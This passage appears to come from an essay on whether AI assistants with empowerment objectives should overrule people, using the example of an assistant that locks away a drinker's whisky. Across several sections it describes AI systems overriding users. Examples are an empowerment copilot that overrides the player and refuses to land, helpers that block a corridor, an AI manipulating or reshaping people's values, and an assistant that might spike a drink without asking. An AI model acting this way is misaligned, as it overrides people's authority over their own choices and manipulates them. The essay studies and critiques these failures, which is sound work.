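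That is very close to an empowerment objective. The parent keeps options open without knowing which ones the child will eventually want, and needn't do what the child asks in the meantime. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), a commentary on the essay, notes that Feinberg compared the person who guards these rights to a trustee, who protects them partly from the child. The assistant that locks the cupboard similarly protects the drinker's options from the drinker.

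But Feinberg's trustee protects the child's options because the child cannot yet choose, and the assistant lacks that reason. The trust also ends. At 18 or so, the child takes over the options and may use them in any way, including by closing most of them. An assistant that maximizes empowerment never hands the options over, because on every day of the drinker's life it has a reason to save her capacities for later days.

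Dworkin describes a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will later see the point of them. The assistant doesn't rely on later approval, and would lock the cupboard even if it were certain that she would still be annoyed about it on Sunday.

Millum doubts that the argument works even for children. According to the argument, because children will be entitled to make certain choices as adults, nobody may make those choices for them now. Millum replies that respecting autonomy means respecting what autonomous people decide now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, Bailu may borrow it, even if Amitabh refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. Children don't yet have this authority, but the drinker does, so by this reasoning her decision on Friday should be respected whatever she would say on Saturday.

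Millum also rejects the idea of keeping as many options open as possible, and finds it more plausible that children are owed a reasonable range of skills and opportunities. A parent who tried to keep every option open would have to prevent a child from spending ten years on the violin. A designer could similarly have the assistant protect only a decent minimum of empowerment over a person's life, and it would then leave the drinker alone. But Millum points out that deciding which options belong in the reasonable range requires other moral considerations, so the right to an open future doesn't determine the range by itself. The designer would also need such considerations to decide what counts as a decent minimum.

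### A right to use, or a quantity to increase

Feinberg replied to both sorts of hard paternalist that self-rule is a right. In a passage Arneson quotes, he wrote that the life a rash person endangers "belongs to him and to no one else", and that for this reason alone the decision must be his. Feinberg called this right personal sovereignty and compared it to national sovereignty. A country that signs away fishing rights in a treaty has fewer options afterwards, but it exercises its sovereignty in signing. A neighbour that invaded to prevent the signing would not make the country more sovereign. Likewise, the drinker exercises self-rule when she decides to spend Friday night drunk. If the assistant locks the cupboard, it preserves more of her capacity but reduces her say over her own life.

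This right also gives the present self authority over the future self. Arneson's example is young people who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, even though they know that older smokers tend to regret it. Under Feinberg's theory, their older selves have no veto. The empowerment calculation, at least without discounting, gives the hour in which a person decides no more weight than any other hour of her life.

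Philosophers describe the underlying disagreement as one between respecting a value and promoting it. Someone who respects honesty won't lie even to prevent five other people from lying, while someone who only wants to promote honesty would tell the lie. Robert Nozick, an American libertarian philosopher, made this point about rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing the total number of rights violations.

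The distinction also applies within a single life. Someone who wants to promote the drinker's freedom would favor locking the cupboard, because she keeps far more capacity than she loses, but someone who respects her freedom as a right would refuse to lock it, however much capacity that would preserve.

Grill distinguishes Feinberg's position from a side constraint, which settles what to do regardless of any other reason. Feinberg disqualified only one kind of reason, the person's own good, and only as a ground for limiting her liberty. Other people's safety still counts, and so does her own good when nobody's liberty is at stake, for instance in deciding whether to put a glass of water by her bed. A designer could build an assistant this way, so that empowerment guides what it offers a person but has no weight in deciding whether to overrule her.

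Grill objects that this produces strange, abrupt changes in what counts as a reason. Suppose two men want to make the nine-in-ten jump, and one is very slightly calmer than the other. If the standard of voluntariness falls between them, the danger to life is an excellent reason to stop the less calm man but no reason at all to stop the calmer one. Feinberg's sliding standard moves the point where this change happens but doesn't make it less abrupt. It seems more natural to say that there is always a reason to save a man's life, and that respect for his liberty sometimes outweighs it. This is Grill's view, and it brings back the weighing that Feinberg wanted to exclude.

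### What each side must accept

Welfare paternalists must accept that somebody other than the skydiver may make the final judgment about whether her 65 minutes are well spent. They also need to know a lot about what people enjoy, and an empowerment objective was meant to avoid having to guess at that. Nor can they object to slavery in principle, because if a man would live better under a kind master, his welfare is no reason to void his slavery contract.

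Defenders of an empowerment objective have a firm objection to slavery, but they must choose between maximizing empowerment and protecting only a minimum of it, and both options are awkward. An assistant that maximizes empowerment will overrule competent adults about a bottle of whisky. If it protects only a minimum, its designers must decide which capacities the minimum includes and how long a person may go without them. They could then allow a night of drinking and forbid lifelong slavery, but they would have to draw that line without guidance from the formula.

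People who treat self-rule as a right must let the calm jumper go to his probable death, and perhaps Tom too. They can't make an exception because stopping either man would take only a moment, since Feinberg insisted, as Begon reports, that there is "no such thing as a 'trivial interference' with personal sovereignty". They also have trouble with the slavery contract. Nozick accepted that a free system would let people sell themselves, but Feinberg, like Mill, allowed the law to refuse. In "Legal Paternalism" he suggested that testing whether such a choice was voluntary would be so difficult and unreliable that the state might presume it was not. That reason depends on how good the tests are. An assistant that had known a man for 20 years might be fairly confident that he meant it, and Feinberg would then have much less reason to stop him from signing.

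## Whether a measure of options can register consent and impaired judgment

The formula for empowerment does not include consent or impaired judgment. Even if an assistant were certain that a man meant to sign himself into slavery, that knowledge would not affect its objective. Recent work on goal-based power partly addresses this omission.

### The same drink, chosen and spiked

Suppose two women have the same amount of alcohol in their blood at ten o'clock. One has been drinking whisky since eight, as she planned. The other asked for lemonade, and someone put vodka in it. In the noise model, with 30% slips, each has 1.95 bits of empowerment and will lose 8.2 bit-hours over four hours, even though the second woman is the victim of a crime.

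Their scores match because empowerment depends only on a person's current state and what could follow from it. An obvious remedy is to include in each state a record of what led to it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do this for goals that concern a sequence of events, such as eating an apple after finishing the coffee. A designer could then label one woman's state "chosen" and the other's "spiked".

The labels don't change the scores. Neither woman can alter her own label, so it is the same in every state she could reach. Each woman still has the same number of possible results and the same chance of slipping, so both still score 1.95 bits.

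Consent affects the score only when it changes what a person can do. If the whisky drinker's friends stop pouring when she tells them to, she has a reliable way of saying yes or no, which is worth one bit on its own. But that bit comes from her power to refuse, so the score would be just as high if her friends had never asked whether she wanted a drink.

The two women's scores can be the same even at eight o'clock, before either has drunk anything. Not drinking the lemonade counts as within the second woman's capacity, even though she has no idea that anything is wrong with it.

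### Steady hands and bad ideas

Because capacity is a maximum, it also assumes perfect judgement. Heitzig and Potham conclude that it suits "fully rational actors".

Suppose alcohol left the drinker's hands steady and affected only her judgement. She could type a furious letter of resignation without a mistake, or climb onto the roof without slipping. All 16 of her actions would still have their intended results, so she would have the same 4 bits as when sober. A sober man whose tremor makes his hand slip one time in ten would have only 3.14 bits, although his judgement is sound.

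Feinberg's test of voluntariness gives the opposite result, since it counts impaired judgment, but not impaired coordination, as a reason to doubt a choice. Drunk people tend to be both clumsy and unwise, so an assistant that measured only clumsiness would often be suspicious at the right times. It would go wrong when only one of the two is present, as in the video-game experiment, where alcohol affected risk-taking but not skill. A stimulant that quickened someone's reactions and made them reckless could even raise the score.

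### Whose knowledge to assume

People accept many restrictions that protect them from themselves. A fence at the top of the stairs stops anyone from jumping down them, sockets keep live wires out of reach, and governments restrict the sale of some dangerous drugs. Critics of empowerment objectives cite these as cases where people are better off being able to do less. Defenders reply that all of these restrictions give up some options to preserve more, because death and disability remove far more options than a fence does. Someone who commits in advance not to use an addictive drug may likewise keep more options than she gives up.

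The critics then object that a rational person would keep away from the edge without a fence, so the fence helps only people who make mistakes. Modelling those mistakes may be about as hard as working out what people want, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. The defenders answer that the machine should rely on its own knowledge instead of modelling human error. A toddler doesn't understand what the fence is for, but the machine can predict that a fall could kill him, so it puts up the fence.

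This answer works for some accidents. If the toddler might stumble whatever he tries to do, the fence makes crossing the landing more reliable and so raises his capacity. Covered sockets likewise help people who might brush against them. But if the danger is that he will walk over the edge on purpose, the assistant can't justify the fence just by knowing about the fall, because capacity is a maximum over what he could do, and he could stay away from the edge. People almost always buy heroin deliberately, so to justify restricting its sale the assistant has to predict what they will choose, which requires the model of human behaviour that the defenders hoped to do without.

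Cannell, who favours empowerment as a goal for AI, has written that estimates of it are "always relative to current knowledge". The remark was about how a creature estimates its own options, such as a newborn baby's options for controlling its limbs and making sounds. A machine that estimates somebody else's options has to decide whose knowledge to use, and neither choice works well alone. If it uses the toddler's knowledge, it counts the stairs as just another place to go and misses the danger. If it uses its own, it counts everything it could tell the drinker how to do as one of her options, even if it never tells her.

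A sensible compromise is to use the assistant's information about the world, but to predict what someone will do from a model of that person. Suppose the assistant has information that the man's packet contains a much stronger sedative than he thinks, and its model of him predicts that he will take his usual dose because he has no reason not to. Together these imply that he may die, so the assistant has a strong reason to tell him. If he already knows exactly what the packet contains, the assistant has no information to add, and any remaining disagreement is about whether the risk is worth taking.

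### Counting goals a fallible person can reach

Heitzig and Potham combine the two kinds of fact in this way. They treat a goal, g, as a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. For each possible goal they calculate C, the discounted chance that the person would attain it if they were pursuing it. C equals 1 if the present state, s, already satisfies the goal. Otherwise

C(s, g) = γ × the expected value of C(s′, g)

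where s′ is the next state and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later success count for less. If the world reaches a final state without satisfying the goal, C is 0. The person's power, in bits, is then

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest an exponent of ζ = 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. Someone who can bring about any of four outcomes for certain has 2 bits. Someone who gets one of the four at random, whatever they do, has −2 bits.

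The expected value in the formula depends on how the person actually behaves, and therefore on her judgement. The human model can mix habit with imperfect choice, and it can make people less rational in some states than in others. A designer could therefore model the drinker's decisions as getting worse as she drinks, even if her coordination is unaffected.

Suppose she has four possible goals for the evening. The chances below are invented and already allow for discounting.

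| Possible goal | Chance when sober | Chance when drunk |
|---|---|---|
| Finish a job application | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Beat a friend at chess | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Cook from a new recipe | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Be drunk tonight | 0.9 | 1 |
| Sum of squares | 3.24 | 1.75 |
| Power in bits | 1.70 | 0.81 |

Being drunk now adds something to the measure because it satisfies one of the goals, but the net effect is still a loss of 0.89 bits. Without the last goal on the list, the loss would be 1.70 bits.

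The credit also makes the assistant less willing to lock the cupboard. Locking it removes the goal of being drunk tonight and leaves her with 1.28 bits. That is better than 0.81 but worse than 1.70, so the assistant locks the cupboard only if it thinks she is more than about 47% likely to drink. Under plain channel capacity, the threshold was about 4%. Most of the difference comes from having only four goals, which makes each one a large share of the total. With 16 goals and the same chances, the threshold falls to about 6%.

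The result therefore depends heavily on how the designer divides up the goals. Suppose the list replaces "be drunk tonight" with nine goals, such as being drunk while listening to each of nine favourite albums, and each has the same chances as before. The sober total is then 9.72 and the drunk total 9.75, so getting drunk makes her slightly more powerful. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that dividing some goals more finely than others can distort the measure. They suggest the alternative of counting every possible state as one goal. The designer then doesn't need to write a list, but somebody still has to decide how finely to divide the world into states.

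The same human model helps with the spiked lemonade, at least before anyone drinks it. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the only possible goals are being sober at ten and being drunk at ten. The woman with the whisky can attain either, which gives her one bit. If the woman with the lemonade wanted to stay sober, she would still drink it, not knowing about the vodka, and fail. She can attain only the goal of being drunk, so her power is zero. Telling her about the vodka would restore the bit, which gives an assistant with this objective a good reason to warn her. A warning would add nothing to her plain capacity, because she could already leave the glass alone.

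By ten o'clock, however, both women are drunk and both have 0.81 bits, so the difference has disappeared again. Being drunk tonight even counts toward the victim's score as an attained goal, because the measure is based on goals a person might have rather than the goals she actually has.

Modelling bad judgement also gives the assistant new reasons to interfere. Heitzig and Potham note that if rationality varies from state to state, the assistant will prefer states in which people are more rational. It will also adjust how many choices it offers. To find the best number when ζ = 2, divide the person's chance of picking the option they want by their chance of picking any other given option, then subtract one. If the drinker picks correctly from 16 options 90% of the time when sober, the ratio is 135 and the best menu has about 134 items. If she picks correctly only half the time when drunk,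 the ratio is 15 and the best menu has about 14. Most drunk people would probably welcome a shorter menu if it still included the drink they wanted.

### Supplying the means of self-harm

Heitzig and Potham also consider whether their assistant would give someone the means to harm themselves. They expect it to weigh the power the person would gain from having the means against the power they would later lose if harmed. It would provide the means only if it believed the person would most probably not come to harm. In their earlier account, the person also has to be "sufficiently rational". Neither account proves that the objective would lead to this behavior.

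The prediction fits ordinary life fairly well. An assistant that supplied kitchen knives, bleach and painkillers to nearly everyone, but not to someone in a suicidal crisis, would behave much as a careful friend would. It would presumably also give the skydiver her parachute, since she will almost certainly land safely. The whisky case is less clear, because the drinker will certainly lose some power for the evening, and whether that counts as harm depends on the goals in the list.

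The test fails to account for how a person reached their decision because it depends only on what they will do with the means. The assistant would refuse a lethal drug to both the old patient in terrible pain and the depressed young man in Feinberg's examples, because both would probably use it. The more settled the old man's decision, the more certain the assistant would be that he would carry it out, and the more firmly it would refuse. Feinberg would count evidence that the decision was settled in the old man's favour.

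### Asking before acting

An assistant that expects people to make mistakes has a reason to check an instruction before acting on it. Heitzig and Potham analyse a case where a person wants the assistant to do one of two things, A or B, such as placing an order for whisky or cancelling it. Each time the assistant asks, the person gives the wrong answer with probability ε. The assistant commits in advance to act once the person has given the same answer k times, so k counts the original instruction and its confirmations. If the answers conflict, the process starts again.

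The person's chance of getting what they want, discounted for delay, is then

C = γ^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k [1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k])

The numerator is the discounted chance that every answer in the first round is right. The part in square brackets is the chance that a round ends in conflicting answers and has to start again. The assistant in this example maximizes only the person's present power, so it picks the k that makes C largest. With γ = 0.99, each question brings a 1% discount, and the values are as follows.

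| k | C with 10% errors | C with 30% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (obey at once) | 0.891 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.816 |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.856 |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.830 |

The assistant asks for one confirmation at a 10% error rate and two at 30%. At the higher rate, requiring three matching answers cuts the chance of eventually doing the wrong thing from 30% to about 7%. An assistant that maximized channel capacity would have no reason to ask, because it makes no allowance for mistakes.

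This resembles Feinberg's temporary interventions because the assistant waits to check what the person wants and then obeys. But Feinberg's pause gets longer as the stakes rise, whereas the formula doesn't include the stakes, so it gives the same number of confirmations for a bag of crisps as for a sedative after a bottle of whisky. An assistant that also cared about the person's later power would have a further reason to delay anything irreversible, because the person can still choose while it waits. That reason is as strong for a calm BASE jumper, whom Feinberg would let jump, as for a confused one.

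The number of questions falls again when the person is badly impaired. At a 49% error rate, the formula has the assistant obey at once, because further answers would be nearly random and asking for them would only waste time. Feinberg would favor waiting when someone is in that condition.

A more serious difficulty is that the proof treats mistakes as independent, so being wrong once makes the person no more likely to be wrong the next time. That is reasonable for a slip of the finger or a misheard word, but not for drunken judgement. If the drinker decides at midnight that the roof is safe, she will very probably still think so a minute later, and three confirmations will show only that she means it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that she has the wrong idea and will stick to it all night. The assistant then does the wrong thing 30% of the time however often it asks. Since each question still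 carries a 1% penalty, the best choice is to obey at once.

Asking her again in the morning would help. If she has a 70% chance of choosing correctly when drunk and 98% when sober, and each step of delay reduces the value of the outcome by 1%, the gain is worth waiting up to 33 steps. That easily covers the night if a step is an hour, but if a step is a minute, the assistant should order whatever she wants at midnight. A designer would probably choose the length of a step for computational reasons, without considering drunk users.

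A promise to obey after a set number of confirmations also has some value in itself, because people can plan better when they know how the assistant will respond. Heitzig and Potham prove that, with a single, perfectly rational person, an assistant never does worse by committing in advance to the policy it would have followed anyway. The drinker would know at seven o'clock what the assistant would do at midnight, though if its policy is to lock the cupboard, the promise only warns her.

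### Influence over things nobody wants

Asking for consent is pointless if the assistant doesn't follow the answer. An assistant that orders whisky whenever the drinker says no, and cancels the order whenever she says yes, gives her the same channel capacity as one that obeys her, because her answers still determine exactly what happens.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a related result about goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. In their example, someone with two possible goals attains whichever one they pursue 90% of the time. Swapping the outcomes means the person never succeeds, but goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits because each outcome still identifies the goal behind it. Goal-based power falls, because it measures whether people achieve their goals.

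They also construct a case in which maximizing capacity leaves someone unable to attain any goal. A person has three turns and four possible goals. One version of the assistant guarantees that the person can attain one goal of their choice, on any turn. That makes 13 possible histories, including the one in which the person does nothing, or 3.70 bits. The other version blocks all four goals and provides seven useless switches. The person can flip one switch or none on each turn, which gives eight results a turn and 512 histories, or 9 bits. An assistant that maximizes capacity chooses the switches. It could likewise take away the drinker's whisky, phone and front-door key and still raise her capacity by giving her a large enough panel of lamps to control.

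The general result is a chain of inequalities:

a minimum set by goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information passing from actions to events ≤ empowerment

People who can reliably attain their goals must therefore have reasonably high empowerment, but high empowerment doesn't guarantee that people can attain any goal. The proof of the lowest step assumes that no course of events satisfies two goals at once and that no goal is already satisfied at the start.

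The two quantities may still be correlated in many ordinary situations. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 50,000 random states in which a person chose among eight actions that led with varying reliability to five outcomes. Every outcome was a possible goal, so useless switches could not arise. The rank correlation between empowerment and the minimum set by goal attainment averaged 0.58, where 1 means the same order. The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation 57.8% of the time. So a designer who wants people to get what they try for should measure that directly, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of these measures is a safe objective by itself.

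### Learning what the person wants

Goal-based power still gives the drinker's actual wish no more weight than the chess or the job application. Heitzig and Potham suggest changing this by combining their measure with an assistance game, in which a machine starts with no information about a person's goals and updates its estimates as it observes the person. The machine would weight each possible goal by how likely the person is to hold it, instead of weighting them all equally. A designer could adjust how fast the machine learns and forgets to get anything between an assistant that only empowers people and one that only pursues what they seem to want.

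In the example with four goals, the weights make a large difference. Suppose being drunk tonight has weight w and the other three goals share the rest equally. If the drinker is sure to drink whenever she can, the assistant prefers leaving the cupboard open to locking it once w passes about 36%. Once w passes about 75%, it scores her as more powerful drunk than sober. She told it on Friday afternoon that she meant to get drunk, so a weight above either threshold seems plausible.

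This is probably the most promising repair, but it brings back the guesswork that an empowerment objective was meant to avoid. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that if a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, watching someone can reveal at most one bit about which goal they have. A woman pouring whisky might want to get drunk, please her friends, fall asleep or forget a quarrel. The machine also has to decide how much a request made at midnight reveals about what she wants. If it treats the sixth glass as evidence of her wishes, it may learn her habits when drunk. To avoid that, it would need a model of how drink distorts her choices, which is the same problem the critics raised about the fence.

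Even if the assistant knew what she wants, it still wouldn't know whether she has agreed to anything. Suppose it is 90% confident that she would like to be drunk by ten. Being drunk would then score higher than being sober, and how she got drunk wouldn't affect the score. So the assistant has some reason to put vodka in her lemonade at eight without asking her. She may want to be drunk and still object to anyone else deciding when it happens. Designers could add a separate rule against drugging people without their agreement, but the rule doesn't follow from any of these measures.

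## Whether options are worth keeping unused

An empowerment objective measures what a person could do, whether or not she ever does it. Someone who stayed sober every Friday to keep her options open but never used any of them would score very well. Commenters on Cannell's 2022 post argued about whether that makes sense. A few experiments show how software behaves when it tries to keep someone else's options open.

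### "Yes and no"

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* ends with a list of objections Cannell expected, including that an AI devoted to people's empowerment would try to make them less interested in sex, video games, drugs and fun in general. Cannell answered "Yes and no". The AI would probably use "clever words" to steer people towards greater future empowerment, and might eventually change some aspects of their minds. But Cannell thought much of fun comes from gaining power, as in most popular kinds of video game, so "it isn't clear that fun (especially in moderation) is sub-optimal".

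The "yes" matters more to the drinker than it may seem. Mill would let an assistant argue with her, but Feinberg counted subtle manipulation among the things that make a choice less voluntary. An assistant that had read all her messages would know which worry to mention at half past eight, and could keep her from drinking whisky every Friday while leaving the bottle in her cupboard.

Charlie Steiner, one of the commenters, objected that an AI of this kind would not care what people wanted power for. It would even oppose their using power, because that often depletes it, and its best strategy would be to persuade or alter people until they wanted only power. Steiner compared a person's changing values to water running downhill, where too many rivers lead to the same ocean and the water that reaches it keeps no trace of where it started.

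Cannell replied that the AI would have no reason to change anyone's long-term values, because for any reasonable set of values, the path that leads to the most power is also the best path in the long run. In Cannell's view, the two paths differ only when people are impatient or plan over a short period. A commenter also argued that even if fun is empowering, it doesn't follow that the AI would favour it. Friendship and status may be more empowering than their opposites, but people want them for other reasons, and an AI searching for the most empowering life might not choose them. The drinker's friends probably add to her power, but an assistant looking for the most useful way to fill her Friday evening might still favour an accountancy course over drinking with them.

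### Saving for later

Cannell put the claim about the long run in mathematical form. Let V(w_t) be how good the world is at time t by a person's own standards, and P(w_t) how much power the person has then. A discount factor β, just below 1, makes later times count for slightly less. The claim is that, for a wide class of values,

best plan for Σ β^t P(w_t) ≈ best plan for Σ β^t V(w_t), as β approaches 1

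If a person is patient enough, an assistant that plans for the person's power could get the same result as one that plans for what the person values.

Patience alone does not have this effect, though. Suppose a woman has $40,000 and 40 years to live, earns no interest, and enjoys each extra dollar in a year a little less than the one before. If she is perfectly patient and cares about every year equally, she should spend $1,000 a year, starting now. An assistant that adds up her options over those years would have her keep the whole $40,000, because money adds to her options only while she still has it.

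If she expected to live 4,000 years, she would spend only $10 a year, and the difference would almost vanish. Cannell's post is largely about a future in which people no longer die of old age, and the claim fits that future much better. Cannell conceded in the comments that death is a large part of the problem for people today.

The comparison with saving also fits drinking badly. Someone who stays sober on Friday can't carry the evening's options over to Saturday as she could unspent money. If she doesn't use her 4 bits of empowerment between nine and one, she has no more of them left afterwards than if she had been drunk. The unused capacity does have some value as insurance, because a sober person copes better if the kitchen catches fire, but a fire is unlikely enough in most homes on most Fridays that this value is small. A BASE jump is more like gambling with savings, because the jumper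 risks future years of life, so the case for preserving options is much stronger there.

### A submarine and a tree

Stephen Zhao gave two examples of people who willingly give up power for a while. Tourists pay to go deep into the ocean in a submarine, where they can do very little, and environmentalists volunteer to be tied to trees. Zhao argued that people sometimes want to commit themselves to a decision and its consequences, even when this leaves them with fewer options. Feinberg made a similar point about countries that sign treaties. The tree protest also depends on giving up the option to leave, because the police could talk a protester into leaving if she were free to walk away at any moment.

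Cannell answered that in most examples like these, people convert one kind of power into another. The tourist exchanges money for knowledge and a good story, which is a social asset. People who spend money on an evening with friends do much the same.

In the simple model with 16 actions, the protester loses at most 32 bit-hours by being tied up for eight hours. If she is certain to save the tree, and a standing tree gives her one extra thing to do, such as climbing it, the gain makes up for the loss in about 23 days. With a one-in-ten chance of success, it takes about 230 days. So she can come out ahead by this measure, but it has little to do with why she is there, since she is probably not protesting so that she can climb the tree later.

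Cannell accepted that some choices don't convert one form of empowerment into another, and gave the example of eating an expensive meal at home alone. Drinking whisky alone is a similar case. Cannell said that in such cases an AI that optimized purely for empowerment "would always choose long term empowerment over any short term gain". Cannell therefore proposed using empowerment only for the long term and having the AI learn what people value in the short term, which Cannell thought much easier to model. This is why the title of the post says "almost".

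This concedes most of the argument about the drinker. Her evening is clearly a short-term choice, so the assistant would have to consult what she wants. Zhao doubted that anyone could easily draw the line between short and long term. An AI with too short a cutoff is short-sighted, while one with too long a cutoff never lets people spend their money. Any fixed cutoff also produces odd results for choices just on either side of it.

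The assistant would also need a way to weigh pleasure against empowerment. Suppose it scores the pleasure of the evening at v and each bit-hour of empowerment at c. Getting drunk then scores higher than staying sober if v is greater than 8.2c, and a skydive at the 2025 American death rate scores higher than staying on the ground if its pleasure scores more than 4.3c. These comparisons depend almost entirely on c, which the formula for empowerment doesn't specify.

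Learning people's short-term values may be harder than Cannell expected, because the most convenient evidence is whether users approve of what an assistant does. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between the public and Anthropic's assistant, Claude. It looked for conversations that risked leaving users with a distorted picture of reality, with value judgements that were not really their own, or acting against their own values. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations where this risk was greater. An assistant that learned from such ratings might therefore learn to please people in ways they would not endorse. However, the paper uses "disempowerment" in a sense much closer to Feinberg's involuntariness than to a loss of channel capacity, and a planned evening of whisky that suits the drinker's values would not obviously count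 as disempowering.

### Giving up power for good

A commenter, JenniferRM, asked what an empowering AI would do if someone decided to die after 500 full years of life. Cannell replied that an AI concerned only with that person's empowerment would never want them to give up. Cannell also argued that any well-designed AI should prevent suicide, because suicidal thinking comes from suffering, and nearly everyone would rather end the suffering than their life if they could. Another commenter mentioned that assisted dying is legal in several countries. Cannell's argument is a strong reason to look for treatment first, but it applies less clearly to a dying patient whose pain nobody can relieve.

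The exchange also applies to much smaller choices. One reply to Cannell was that if people need influence over the machine to give up all their power, they probably also need that influence to give up a little. Cannell answered that nobody would have to negotiate, since an AI built to empower people would give them power over itself. But the power to overrule an assistant is an option like any other. An assistant that predicts what the drinker will do would let her overrule it about the cupboard on most days but not on Fridays.

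### The copilot that would not land

Zhao supported the objection with an experiment. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained a software copilot for Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down between two flags. The copilot could not see where the flags were. It saw the lander's position and movement and the player's last 20 commands, and it replaced a command only when it estimated that another would do better by some margin. It learned from a reward of the form

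R = R_task + c × E

where R_task covers landing and crashing, E is an estimate of the player's empowerment, and c is its weight. Channel capacity takes too long to compute during a game, so the program tried ten random continuations from each state and measured how widely the lander's final positions varied. The player and the copilot share the controls, so E reflects what the two of them can do together.

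This worked well with a small weight, c = 0.001. One simulated pilot gave the wrong command 30% of the time, the same error rate as the drinker's in the noise model. It landed 11.6% of the time alone, 8.5% with a copilot trained without E, and 30.7% with the empowerment copilot. Du and colleagues then had 20 people play 50 rounds with each copilot, and these players landed 33% of the time with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other. The participants also reported that the empowerment copilot made parts of the game easier, though the difference in how much control they felt could have been due to chance.

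When the researchers set the weight on empowerment too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. It stayed up because landing ends the flight and a lander in the air can still go anywhere, which is much the same reason an agent keeps back from a cliff edge. Players in the main comparison flew only with weights of 0.001 and zero, so that comparison didn't measure how people respond to a copilot that won't land.

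Cannell replied that nearly every machine-learning system fails under some settings, and that the game is too short to test the idea. If the lander had limited fuel and the pilot could expect years of life on the surface, landing safely would clearly give the pilot more power than hovering. This is a good answer for spacecraft, but it doesn't help people whose choice has no particular effect on what they can do later, such as someone who watches fish from a submarine and forgets about them within days.

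Zhao did not accept that the weight was just a setting, because the point of the proposal was that human empowerment would be safe to maximize, and here more of it made things worse. The researchers also used what the pilots wanted to decide how much empowerment should count, since they tried values from 0.00001 to 10 and kept the one that produced the most landings. Designers could do the same for the drinker only if they already had a view on how often she should get her whisky.

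Du and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence for ignoring goals. In another test, blocks hemmed in a simulated person at the centre of a grid, and a helper could move the blocks. A helper that guessed the person's goal from two candidates succeeded every time when the true goal was one of them, and the person took 2.57 steps on average. When the true goal was not one of the candidates, the success rate fell to 55%, because the helper sometimes put a block on the square the person was trying to reach. A helper that maximized empowerment succeeded every time, though the person needed 4.8 steps. Keeping options open is a good policy for a helper that may be badly wrong about what someone wants, but the drinker has told her assistant what she wants.

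### The helper at the mouth of the tunnel

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, ran the tunnel experiment that Cannell cites. They first trained a software "leader" to fetch an apple from the far end of a dead-end corridor, then trained a helper to assist it. The helper's only reward was the variety of states the leader could reach within 1, 3 or 12 steps, so it never learned that the apple was worth anything.

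The helper blocked the corridor when its horizon was short but not when it was long, so Franzmeyer and colleagues concluded that designers can avoid this failure by making the helper look far enough ahead.

But they also tried Du and colleagues' method in the same corridor and got the opposite result. With a horizon of one step, the helper left the entrance clear, but at both 3 and 12 steps it blocked the entrance. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspected that this method's estimate mixed the helper's own options with the leader's. A longer horizon is therefore not enough by itself, and anyone who relies on one has to be sure whose options the program is counting.

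Both experiments used small games and programs built before language models became everyday assistants, so they are weak evidence about how a current system would behave. They are better evidence about the objective of keeping options open, because each program did this as intended and, as a result, kept someone away from the place they were trying to reach.

### Cooks and programmers

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* later tested a helper on a harder task, the game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The other cook was a program trained to imitate human players, so no real people took part. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored about 91 with the empowerment helper and 69 with a helper that acted at random. The paper describes conflict with people's own goals as perhaps the main risk of the method. For example, a couple who decide to have a child will have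 far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that tries to stop them for that reason.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* brought the idea to language models in October 2025. The training method cuts off a program that somebody has written at a random point. A language model estimates how likely the code that follows is, and the assistant learns to supply the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold and then stop.

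Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one on programming problems, for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. Of these, 78% said they would rather use the empowerment assistant. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and deleted less of the code they had accepted. Some of them may have preferred it partly for its brevity, because it made fewer suggestions and they were about half as long. But in simulations it beat assistants trained to make short suggestions or limited to them. All the tests used competition-style programming problems, and the participants wanted working code.

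This version of empowerment takes predictable actions off people's hands, on the grounds that such actions carry little information about the future and so contribute little to a person's influence over it. The paper suggests that future assistants could act automatically whenever they infer that the user predictably would. If the drinker orders a bottle every Friday at six, such an assistant would order it for her, because its training is based only on how predictable the next step is, not on what she will be able to do at midnight. It could therefore supply her with whisky while another assistant, also said to maximize her empowerment, locks it in a cupboard.

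Researchers have also begun to measure how well ordinary assistants support people's control over their own lives. One part of *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether a language model helps a simulated student learn. The student asks for guidance but not the answer, and the model scores well if it gives useful help without revealing the answer. This help both respects the student's request and builds their abilities. Those two aims would conflict if the student just wanted the answer so they could finish sooner and go to the pub.

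### Other people's options

Locking the cupboard also keeps the whisky from the drinker's two friends. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues studied this kind of side effect in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (November 2025). They placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, and trained the assistant to serve only the user. In some runs the assistant maximized the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and in others it inferred the user's goal and helped with that. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

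The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, with 100 layouts in each row.

| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

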